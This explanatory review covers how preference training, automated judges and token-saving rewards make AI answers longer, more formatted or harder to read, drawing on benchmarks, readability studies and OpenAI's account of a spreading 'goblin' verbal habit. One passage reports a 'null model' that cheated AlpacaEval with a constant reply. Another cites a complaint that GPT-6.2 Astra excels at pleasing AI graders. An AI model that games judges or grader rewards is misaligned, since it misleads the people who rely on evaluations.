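| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 235 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 569 | 585 | 1,536 | 896 |
| GLM-4.6 | 1,064 | 411 | 1,318 | 931 |
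| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, gave the longest answers of the 76 models, followed by GLM-4.6 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The estimate for GLM-4.5 is uncertain by nearly 500 characters either way, so its answers may not be longer than those of GLM-4.6. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the table, gave the shortest answers.

Some of the long answers were also formulaic. When asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek-V3.2 called the question excellent, named Alexander Fleming, told the story under several headings and then summarised it. Other extra text may be more useful. When Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica as the largest desert, it explained that deserts are defined by low rainfall and needn't be hot. YapBench counts that explanation as excess, but many people who expected the Sahara would want it.

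Borisov and colleagues suspect that preference training and automated judges cause the extra length, but their benchmark can't show this because it measures only finished models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also trained with RLHF. Newer models tended to write more, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. In the GLM series, the average excess fell from 1,427 characters to 66 over two model updates, so a developer can apparently remove most of the extra length, whatever its cause.

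### Length and style in automated judging

AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark from 2023, shows how easily a model could gain from a judge's bias towards longer answers. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the model's win rate. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself by definition. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that a single added instruction to be concise lowered this score to 22.9%, while one asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

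Their correction resembles Arena's style control. A regression predicts the judge's choice from the model's strength, the difficulty of the prompt and a length term:

φ · tanh((length of answer − length of baseline answer) / standard deviation)

Because the tanh function flattens out, a very long answer gains little more than a fairly long one. The program estimates a separate length coefficient, φ, for each model, whereas Arena estimates one for all models. It then corrects the score by setting the length term to zero and recalculating the win rate. If φ is 0.5, a model that matches the baseline in quality but writes answers one standard deviation longer wins 59% of comparisons before the correction and 50% after.

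| Model | Told to be concise | No instruction | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), original | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), corrected | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |

The correction worked well for GPT-4 Turbo but barely narrowed the range for the older GPT-4. Some of the remaining range may reflect real differences in quality, since an instruction to be concise can remove useful content. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected score could still vary between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested.

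After the correction for length, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena didn't yet adjust for style, and its voters liked long answers too. The judge had probably given length even more weight than they did, since removing its effect brought the two rankings closer, but the improvement was small enough that chance could explain it. The open models trained with RLHF lost the most places, as one would expect if their developers had tuned them to AlpacaEval or similar judges.

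Correcting for length didn't make the benchmark safe from cheating. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every prompt and achieved a corrected win rate of 86.5%. Constant replies that only praised themselves scored under 1%, so the result shows a security flaw and isn't evidence that length or style raises scores.

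*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about judges' taste. The researchers asked judges to compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, as well as overall. Across the models they tested, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness, although the judges weren't told to put style first. The near-perfect correlation doesn't prove that style drove the choice, because the same judges gave all six verdicts, and a judge that already likes an answer may mark up its style too.

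The team also damaged the answers of a small Llama-based model on purpose and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A judge should penalise a false fact more than a sarcastic tone. The comparison with brevity is less fair, because the rewriting model was instructed to shorten each answer as much as it could, which surely made some explanations worse. Even so, a developer who trained a model against this judge would have gained far more by adding words than by checking facts.

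### Whether newer judges have the same tastes

All of those judges date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones show less bias toward long answers in at least some tests, but several still strongly prefer formatted answers.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Other pairs compared an answer with a version nearly three times as long. Each score in the table below is the share of verdicts favouring the formatted or longer version minus the share favouring the other, so a judge with no preference would score zero.

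The last column comes from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human verdicts. The study calculated the correlation between the difference in length between two answers and the judge's choice.

| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for the longer version | Correlation with length on MT-Bench |
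|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.0031 |

Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including models released in early 2026, and concluded that the bias towards length had become small. Yet three of the same judges clearly favoured the longer version in Soumik's test. The two methods must be measuring different things. On ordinary pairs like those in MT-Bench, a judge could reward useful detail in some answers and punish padding in others, and the two effects would cancel out. Norman and colleagues also warn against generalising beyond the one set of judging instructions they used.

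Soumik's judges did respond to content. When one answer was a truncated copy of the other, all five picked the complete version at least 88% of the time. But they favoured formatting much more than human readers did. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two annotators are very few, and other readers may like headings more.

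In the most recent results, from October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*) padded the better of two answers and counted how often a judge changed its verdict. They subtracted the changes that occurred when they just repeated the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padding. All five of the 2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, marked padded answers down and rejected some better answers as a result. The order of the two answers, which strongly biased earlier judges, had little effect on these five.

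The test instructed the judges to ignore length, so the researchers count both reactions as bias. Readers, however, would welcome a penalty for padding. Training a model against such a judge may produce shorter answers, perhaps even the compressed prose that some reasoning models write. Tone still affected the new judges, which could reject the better answer when it was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The study didn't test headings or bullet points, so it can't show whether the 2026 judges still have the preference for formatting that Soumik found.

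### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A judge's biases can affect training even if they never change its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Fake citations, claims about what most people prefer and changes of tone or order often moved these probabilities by more than 0.10 without changing the winner. Such shifts would not affect a leaderboard that counts wins, but if the probabilities were used as rewards, training could reinforce whatever raised them.

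Even with a KL penalty, a slight preference among readers can make a feature much more common in a model's answers. Suppose readers choose an answer containing a playful metaphor 52.5% of the time, other things being equal. A reward model that learns this preference accurately scores the answer 0.1 points higher. At a penalty strength of β = 0.04, which Singhal and colleagues normally used, the optimal model multiplies the metaphor's odds by e^(0.1/0.04), or about twelve, so the metaphor goes from 1% of answers to 11%. If readers choose the answer with the metaphor 55% of the time, the metaphor ends up in 60% of answers.

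The numbers in this example are invented, and real training usually stops short of the optimum. But the reward model in the example judges each individual answer correctly. People compare two answers to one prompt, so their choices don't measure how tiresome a phrase becomes by the fiftieth time they read it. This could explain much formulaic writing, even if no judge has bad taste.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents the spread of a verbal habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increases didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a bigger one.

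The creatures were concentrated in answers to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as everywhere else. The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of this. OpenAI also compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets the company examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher.

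The side effect came from a reward that OpenAI had designed to give a personality its style. Benchmarks played no part in it, and no drop in test scores drew attention to it.

Goblins also appeared in answers without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only when that prompt was used. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred to answers without the prompt, and that it grew stronger because the company used some of the model's own outputs, which could include the rewarded mentions, as examples for later fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

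The Nerdy reward measurably favoured mentions of creatures, but its role in spreading them is inferred from two rates that rose together, which could have a common cause. A stronger test would be to repeat the training without that reward and count the goblins, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this also removed the prompt that asked for playfulness.

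GPT-5.5 fits OpenAI's explanation better. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it had to add a written instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, to reduce mentions of goblins.

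## Rewards for correct answers and text that is hard to read

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks a model's result, and nobody has to read the rest of what the model wrote. People complain less about padding in the output of models trained this way than about text that is dense, abrupt and hard to follow.

These models write out their working in a reasoning trace before they give the final answer that the user reads. Products often hide or summarise the trace, and a confusing trace may do the user no harm if the answer is clear. Evidence about traces therefore doesn't automatically apply to answers.

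### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model without the usual fine-tuning on example answers first. It used the two standard RLVR rewards, one for correct results and one for the required format.

According to DeepSeek's paper on the model, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the model's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%.

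The same paper describes the output as often unsuitable for reading. The model mixed languages, such as English and Chinese, within one trace. Its responses could also lack the formatting that helps a user find the answer, which is nearly the opposite of the fault public votes encourage.

### What one training step rewards

DeepSeek's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), shows why this could happen. In each step, the model writes a group of G answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward R, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then compares each answer with the group's average:

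Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G)/G

The result is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem and four are right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a right answer switches from English to Chinese halfway through, training reinforces the switch along with the mathematics. Training also discourages a clear explanation in an answer that goes wrong only in the last line of arithmetic.

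If all 16 answers are right, every advantage is zero, so a clear solution gets no more credit than a muddled one. The reward doesn't favour muddled writing either, so the style can drift unless a particular style helps the model reach right answers.

For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. This made the traces easier to read but slightly reduced performance. The reward covers only one part of readability, since a trace can be entirely in English and still make no sense.

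A benchmark that scores only accuracy doesn't show whether people can read a model's reasoning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA on examples of reasoning in Greek. Before the fine-tuning, none of 1,000 reasoning traces was in Greek, even when the question was. Afterwards, about 98% of traces were in the language of the question. Accuracy hardly changed, with the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scoring 76.5%, against 77.2% for the original model. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the score by 7.7 points, far more than this 0.7-point difference.

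One of the fine-tuned models was then trained with RLVR, which rewarded accuracy but not the use of Greek. It still reasoned in Greek 98.2% of the time. The training also fixed some presentation faults, cutting the share of responses without the requested answer line from 24% to 2.5%.

RLVR therefore doesn't have to make traces harder to read. A model that already writes readable traces may keep doing so, whereas R1-Zero started without any examples to learn this from. However, the Greek models were trained on a single machine with eight processors, and a much longer run might have made their traces less readable.

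### How fourteen models write to users

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) provide the most detailed evidence about final answers in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* They counted how often 14 models used features of grammar and wording that earlier psychological experiments had linked to slower or harder reading.

Nine of the models were at or near the frontier: four from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5), three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), and two open-weight Chinese models (GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5). The other five were small open models at different stages of training, two from Meta's Llama 3.1 series and three from the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 series.

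Twelve of the models held chats on ten everyday topics, such as getting a first dog, usually for 12 turns. The nine larger models also looked for bugs in five public code repositories and discussed them with the owner. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the human in both settings. The 14 models wrote 980 essays in total on seven school assignments. The researchers analysed only the replies that ended each turn, so their results cover final answers but not traces.

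| Feature | Example from a model | Likely source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" (Kimi K2.5) | Unusual word order, with no word to announce the clause |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" (Claude Fable 5) | The reader has to reinterpret the word |
| Lifeless subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | "A song doesn't ask you to turn melancholy into a calendar item" (GPT-5.6 Terra) | Readers use such clues to work out who did what |
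| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" (Claude Sonnet 5) | Unclear which noun describes which |
| Long gap between related words | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" (Claude Sonnet 5) | The reader must remember "guitar" until "teaches" |
| Word pair absent from a reference collection | "verified red against the original" (Claude Opus 5) | Unexpected words take longer to read |
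| Unpredictable wording overall | "not really a gear trap" (GPT-5.6 Sol) | The same |

Opus 5 used a phrase about red tests four times in one coding session. The phrase presumably meant that each test had failed on the old code, but the repository's owner would have had to guess its meaning.

For the last row, Clark and colleagues calculated perplexity, which measures how badly a simple statistical model predicts each word from the two words before it:

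perplexity = exp(−average of log P(word | two previous words))

A perplexity of 100 means that the words were about as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely ones. The researchers adjusted the gaps between related words for sentence length, because longer sentences leave room for longer gaps.

### Comparing the models with people and with paraphrases

Clark and colleagues compared the models' chats with film and television subtitles, their coding replies with Stack Exchange posts, and their essays with 2,934 high-scoring essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. All nine larger models used rare word sequences more often than people did, and more often gave lifeless subjects verbs normally used for living things. In conversation, most of these models also had longer gaps between related words, more stacked nouns and more object relative clauses without "that".

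The human writing isn't a very close match for the models' writing. It includes film dialogue, for example, which rarely covers practical questions such as how to rent a flat. All nine models exceeded people on two features, but the study's only human figures for those features come from schoolchildren's essays. The models weren't asked to write like students, and a professional adult's essays might also contain rarer word pairs than a fifteen-year-old's.

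The researchers' other comparison avoids this problem. They used a program to translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which should keep the meaning roughly the same but make the wording more ordinary. For example, "calendar it" might come back as "put it on the calendar". If a feature is rarer after the round trip, the model could have expressed the same content another way.

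After the round trip, text from nearly all the larger models had fewer rare word pairs and lower perplexity. Nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that" mostly became rarer. Relative clauses with "that" became more common, which suggests that the models tend to leave out optional words. Stacked nouns and long gaps also became rarer in chat and coding, but not in the essays, where differences were generally smaller. The researchers speculate that long exchanges encourage more compression than a single prompt does.

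Machine translation tends to make any text more ordinary, so it may remove some rare constructions. But it can't be responsible for the whole effect, because the text of the Llama models and of Olmo's base and instruct versions changed much less when translated.

Within the Olmo family, the differences grew from the base model to the instruct model to the reasoning model, Olmo Think, where they were as large as in frontier models. All three have 7 billion parameters and come from the same developer, which makes the comparison suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR. The developer also gave the reasoning model different example texts to imitate, and a technical fault in the study gave Olmo Think a different system prompt from the one the researchers intended.

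Anthropic's models changed in the other direction, so a newer and more capable model can evidently write more plainly than an older one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower on text difficulty than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in three settings). In eight of them the 95% intervals didn't overlap. The comparisons aren't independent, since several measures come from the same ten chats and five coding sessions, but a result this lopsided is unlikely to be luck.

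### Whether readers would struggle

Clark and colleagues didn't ask anyone to read the text. They relied on earlier experiments, usually on carefully constructed sentences, to link their features to reading difficulty, and that link may be weak in ordinary prose. Few readers would struggle with "the job you hate", for example, and the study's examples of nouns used as verbs include "cushions" and "mirrors", which are common verbs. A model's text could score higher on several of these measures without being harder to understand.

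The features may matter more in combination. The study opens with a parody that, in a couple of lines, uses an object relative clause, stacked nouns and a noun as a verb, and describes a sentence as eating something. In *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, a plain-language account of the study, Physics arXiv Blog (2026) remarks that one such flourish is refreshing but a continuous stream is tiresome. That seems right, and counts of separate features don't measure this combined effect.

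A direct test would give some readers the models' original replies and others a plainer version with the same content, then time how long they take to read and ask them questions about the content. Replies from Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 would also be worth comparing the same way, since it isn't yet known whether people understand the newer model's replies faster.

### Training a small model to save tokens

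Clark and colleagues suspect that models pick up this style because their developers train them to be correct while using few tokens. Every token costs money to generate, and a model working on a long task can only take into account the text that fits in its context window. The researchers couldn't rerun a frontier model's training, so they tested the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model.

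The model's task was to turn a structured description of an event into a sentence. Given "he" as the sender, "a book" as the thing mailed and "the kids" as the recipients, the model could write "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids". Both were correct, but the first was one token shorter. The training also included sentences with an optional "that", such as "knew (that) the answer was wrong". As a control, it included pairs of equal length, such as "picked up the book" and "picked the book up".

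The reward for a sentence y was

R = c · f − λ · |y|

where c is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly and 0 otherwise, f is 1 if it has the right format and 0 otherwise, |y| is its length in tokens, and λ sets the price of a token. The researchers tried prices of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The highest was severe, since a correct sentence of ten tokens earned nothing.

Suppose λ is 0.01 and the model writes 16 correct sentences, half with seven tokens and half with eight. The rewards are 0.93 and 0.92, so the advantages are +0.005 and −0.005. These are tiny, but once the model always gets the event right, they are the only advantages left, and they always push the model towards shorter sentences.

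Many versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. In this example the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages would become +1 and −1. A group with eight right answers, eight wrong ones and no length penalty would have the same advantages, so training would reinforce saving one token as strongly as answering correctly. Clark and colleagues left out the division for this reason, but a developer who combined the division with a length penalty could put far more pressure on wording than the small value of λ suggests.

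A KL penalty of strength β should limit the effect. At the optimum, a form that saves Δ tokens has its odds multiplied by e^(λΔ/β). The researchers used β = 0.04 in half of their runs. If the starting model used the short form half the time, the formula gives these shares:

| Price per token (λ) | Share of short forms, one token saved | Share of short forms, two tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
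| 0.01 | 56% | 62% |
| 0.03 | 68% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 99% |

With β = 0, there is no such limit, and the model can keep moving towards the short form until training ends.

With the KL penalty, the model's preference for short forms rose gradually with λ. Without the KL penalty, even the smallest per-token length penalty made the model leave out the optional "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it was trained on. People are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which probably helps their listeners.

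In runs with neither a length penalty nor a KL penalty, the model's preference for the short form ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. Rewarding only correctness could apparently push the model into a rigid habit without favouring either form, and a length penalty determined which form it settled on. Larger models trained without a KL penalty could drift in the same way.

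The model also began to drop "that" in a few constructions it hadn't practised, such as "was sure that" and "so that". Of four less closely related constructions, only one shifted. Without the KL penalty, the model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house". It didn't start replacing passive sentences with shorter active ones or "in order to" with "to". The fourth could hardly change, because the original model already chose "all the cookies" over "all of the cookies" nearly every time.

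So a length penalty can change a model's grammar without anyone asking it to write densely. The experiment falls far short of explaining how GPT-5.6 or Claude writes, because the model is tiny, the task is artificial, and both forms of these sentences are easy to read. It also tests only RLVR with a length penalty. RLVR without one can make text longer, as it did with R1-Zero, whose traces grew to thousands of tokens as it learned to check its work. Nobody outside the companies knows how heavily the developers of the nine larger models penalised length, or whether they applied the penalty to traces, answers or both.

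### GPT-5.2 and the case for neglect

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a simpler explanation at a town hall for developers in January 2026. Someone asked him about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5, a February 2025 model that OpenAI had promoted partly for its writing. He replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*.

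He said that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited bandwidth "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". He hoped that later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5.

The benchmark results fit this account. In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected scores and reactions after the model's December release. OpenAI's score had risen from 38.8% to 70.9% on GDPval, which compares models' work with that of professionals on tasks such as making spreadsheets and presentations. The test has no answer key. Human judges compare the work, and they can prefer a model's spreadsheet while still disliking its prose.

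Many of the users Mowshowitz quotes found GPT-5.2 cold or argumentative, which isn't the same as hard to read. Some praised it for leaving out fluff. One found it more concise than GPT-5.1 but also more technical, as if it was trying to sound clever. People chose to post these reactions, so they give an idea of the complaints but not of how common they were.

Altman's admission is good evidence that the writing had got worse, since he had no reason to invent the problem. He is less reliable on the cause, because neglect is a comfortable explanation for a company that can fix it with more attention, and he may not have known whether the coding and reasoning training had itself damaged the prose. Neglect also doesn't explain why the writing got worse in this particular way. A company that stops working on style might expect its new model to write about as well as the old one.

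### Compression and leaking traces

If pressure to save tokens makes text hard to read, answers should contain fewer optional words and more packed phrases, and Clark and colleagues found both. But some of the features they counted need another explanation. For example, the remark that a song doesn't ask you to turn melancholy into a calendar item is no shorter than a plain version. It sounds more like the playful style that OpenAI rewarded in its "Nerdy" personality, which had the side effect of making its models mention goblins. Preference training may therefore explain some of the sentences in which inanimate subjects take lively verbs.

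The style of the reasoning trace may also carry over into the final answer. A trace is a set of notes for the model's own use, and it can contain abbreviations, labels the model has made up, and corrections in the middle of a sentence. The same network writes the trace and the answer, so training that makes this style more likely in the trace could also make it more likely in the answer. The model can also copy the style of its trace, which is in its context when it writes the answer.

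*GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* includes one user's report that when he asked GPT-5.2 to explain an answer, it would break off mid-sentence to say that something wasn't right and that it was checking. The logic was very hard to follow. When he asked it to walk him through its thought process instead, the explanation was wonderful. The model could evidently explain itself clearly, but whether it did depended on how he worded the request.

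Reasoning text itself sometimes ends up in the reply, which is a cruder kind of leak. Clark and colleagues had to delete such text from three of Kimi K2.5's essays. Olmo Think's results are also consistent with leaking, since it was the only one of the five small models that wrote reasoning traces and the only one whose final answers resembled those of the frontier models. But the answers of a model trained to save tokens would look much the same, so the Olmo results can't distinguish leaking from compression.

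Switching off the reasoning trace would help to separate these explanations. If a model writes more plainly when it answers immediately, it was probably copying its own notes. If its answers stay dense, the habit has become part of how it writes, and the researcher would have to look for the cause in training. To test whether a length penalty makes the model compress its prose, a developer could remove the penalty and keep the rest of the training the same. To test whether the cause is neglect of writing, the developer could add training on writing and leave the mathematics and coding training unchanged. Claude Opus 5.5 may be an example of such work, but Anthropic could have changed several things between the two models.

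These explanations can all be true of one model. Token prices and working notes can make its prose worse while a team busy with coding doesn't correct it. *Is AI getting *worse* at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) quotes in full a call for new companies in which Jared Friedman of Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, combines the explanations. He describes the decline in writing as structural, because the rewards that make models good at code "actively flatten voice and style", and adds that the big labs will always put coding first. He gives no evidence that the rewards have this effect, and he wants to fund companies that would profit if they did.

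### The newest models

Developers seem to have noticed the complaints. In *Vibe Check*, a September review for the technology publication Every, Parrott and Shipper (2026) recall the first Claude Fable as the most powerful coding model they had tested but "slow and hard to understand". They found Fable 5.1 friendlier. Anthropic said testers found that Fable 5.2, released in November, communicated more clearly than earlier Fable models.

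Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, repeats Anthropic's claim but still uses the cheaper Opus 5.5 for editing because he finds it "actively better there". He recommends Fable 5.2 for long and difficult tasks. He notes that Opus 5.5 still scored slightly higher on two tests in which a judge assesses finished work, while Fable 5.2 scored higher on many others. One writer's preference is weak evidence, but it matches the direction of Clark and colleagues' results for Opus 5.5. Clark and colleagues tested the first Fable, not 5.2, so there are no comparable counts for the new model.

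OpenAI is openly pushing its latest models to be brief. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Many of the tokens saved could come from traces, which users don't read, but the answers have changed too. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that OpenAI's guide for developers describes Astra as more concise by default and suggests that they reconsider prompts telling it to be concise.

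Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges that feedback on Astra has been mostly negative. His main complaint is that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. He is less concerned with its sentences. At the launch, Altman conceded that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with" and promised to prioritise this. His remark covers more than prose, but it is close to what he had said about GPT-5.2 ten months earlier.

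### How an answer can be both too long and too dense

Preference training tends to make answers longer, because people and reward models tend to favour longer ones. A length penalty has the opposite effect because it lowers the reward for every token, including the small words that help a reader follow the text. A program that checks only the result gives no reward for keeping those words.

The two pressures needn't cancel out, because they can act on different parts of an answer. Preference training affects how many points an answer makes and whether it adds headings and a summary, while pressure to save tokens affects how many words each point gets.

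A plain tip for someone who can't sleep might read: "Coffee in the evening will probably affect your sleep more than your choice of pillow, so drink it earlier in the day." A compressed version might be: "Caffeine timing beats pillow upgrades: front-load your coffee." The compressed version has 8 words instead of 22, but it leaves out "probably". An answer with ten compressed tips is also longer than one with three plain tips, at 80 words against 66, and the reader has to decode every line.

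A simple calculation shows how training could produce compressed text. Suppose that a reward model adds 0.15 for each tip, regardless of wording, and a length penalty subtracts 0.01 per word. A plain tip of 22 words loses 0.07, while a compressed tip of 8 words gains 0.07. The best policy is to keep adding compressed tips until the reward model stops rewarding more of them. These numbers are invented, and developers may apply the two pressures at different stages instead of in one reward. Clark and colleagues tested only the length penalty, so the combined effect remains a conjecture.

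If this is right, telling such a model to be concise could make its text even harder to read, because the model can shorten a list of ten tips by cutting more small words from each one and keeping all ten. It would be better to ask for the three most important tips in full sentences.

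## How well scores predict what users prefer and achieve

A benchmark is useful to someone choosing a model if it gives higher scores to the models people prefer, even if it doesn't measure how an answer reads. Benchmarks often do this when comparing weak models with strong ones. Scores predict less well which of the best few models people will like, and how much people will achieve with a model's help.

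### Weak models and strong ones

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) made the case for benchmarks in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*. They paid 2,104 people to compare the conversations of four chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, with those of GPT-3.5. The prompts included requests for a minestrone recipe and for a friendlier way to tell someone to stop taking the writer's parking space. At least three people rated each pair on a seven-point scale, for 11,291 single replies and 2,081 longer conversations. The researchers then correlated the ratings with the models' scores on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks.

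Most of the correlations between benchmark scores and ratings were strongly positive. HellaSwag was among the best predictors, even though a small model can learn to pick most of the correct answers without seeing the questions. A flawed test can therefore still rank models in roughly the right order. However, ratings for help with language and for open questions had no clear link with most benchmarks. On safety, and on prompts meant to provoke dishonest or harmful replies, ratings tended to fall as benchmark scores rose.

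Four models are very few for measuring correlations, since a correlation over four points has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Larger Llama 2 models are also better than smaller ones at most things, so any two measures that improve with size will correlate, even if they have nothing else in common. Model size alone would probably have predicted people's ratings too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that three underlying dimensions accounted for all the correlations, but correlations over four models can never have more than three. They also predicted each model's ratings fairly accurately from a formula fitted to the other three models, but they warn against reading too much into this.

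The rank correlation of 0.72 between the French arena's raw votes and the Epoch Capabilities Index is more realistic because it covers models from many developers. It is still high enough that benchmarks can help rule out weak models.

### Why the top few are harder to put in order

Suppose six older models score 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a benchmark, and voters give them ratings of 1000, 1070, 1150, 1210, 1290 and 1350. Four newer models score 88, 89, 90 and 91, with ratings of 1430, 1420, 1410 and 1400. The correlation between score and rating is 0.996 across all ten models, but −1 among the newest four, where the top scorer is the model voters liked least. The high overall correlation comes almost entirely from the older models, which few people are still choosing between.

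A complete reversal is an extreme case, but the problem is general. If vote ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points across models and a benchmark predicts them with correlation r, the typical error of a prediction is 100·√(1 − r²). When the benchmark predicts that one model leads another by D points, the chance that it really does is

Φ(D / (100·√(2(1 − r²))))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This assumes that the errors for the two models are independent.

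| Predicted lead, in points | Chance of the right order at r = 0.95 | Chance of the right order at r = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 54% |
| 24 | 71% | 60% |
| 50 | 87% | 69% |
| 100 | 99% | 85% |
| 200 | over 99% | 98% |

In mid-November 2026, the first model on Arena led the seventh by 24 points. With a gap of that size, even an excellent benchmark would rank the two models in the wrong order about three times in ten.

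Models with identical scores can also suit different people. Snorkel AI (2026) reported a three-way tie on Senior SWE-Bench, its test of coding agents. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced what the company calls a tasteful solution to 33 tasks, or 34.7%. All three models solved 13 of the same tasks, but another 42 were solved by only one or two of them. A programmer whose work resembled those 42 tasks could have had good reason to prefer one of the three.

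### Giving some questions more weight

Even if a benchmark's total score predicts preferences poorly, some of its questions may predict them well. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) looked for such questions among 21,065 from five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA. It started with the results of 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

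An ordinary benchmark counts every question equally. Their method, BenchAlign, learns a weight w for each one:

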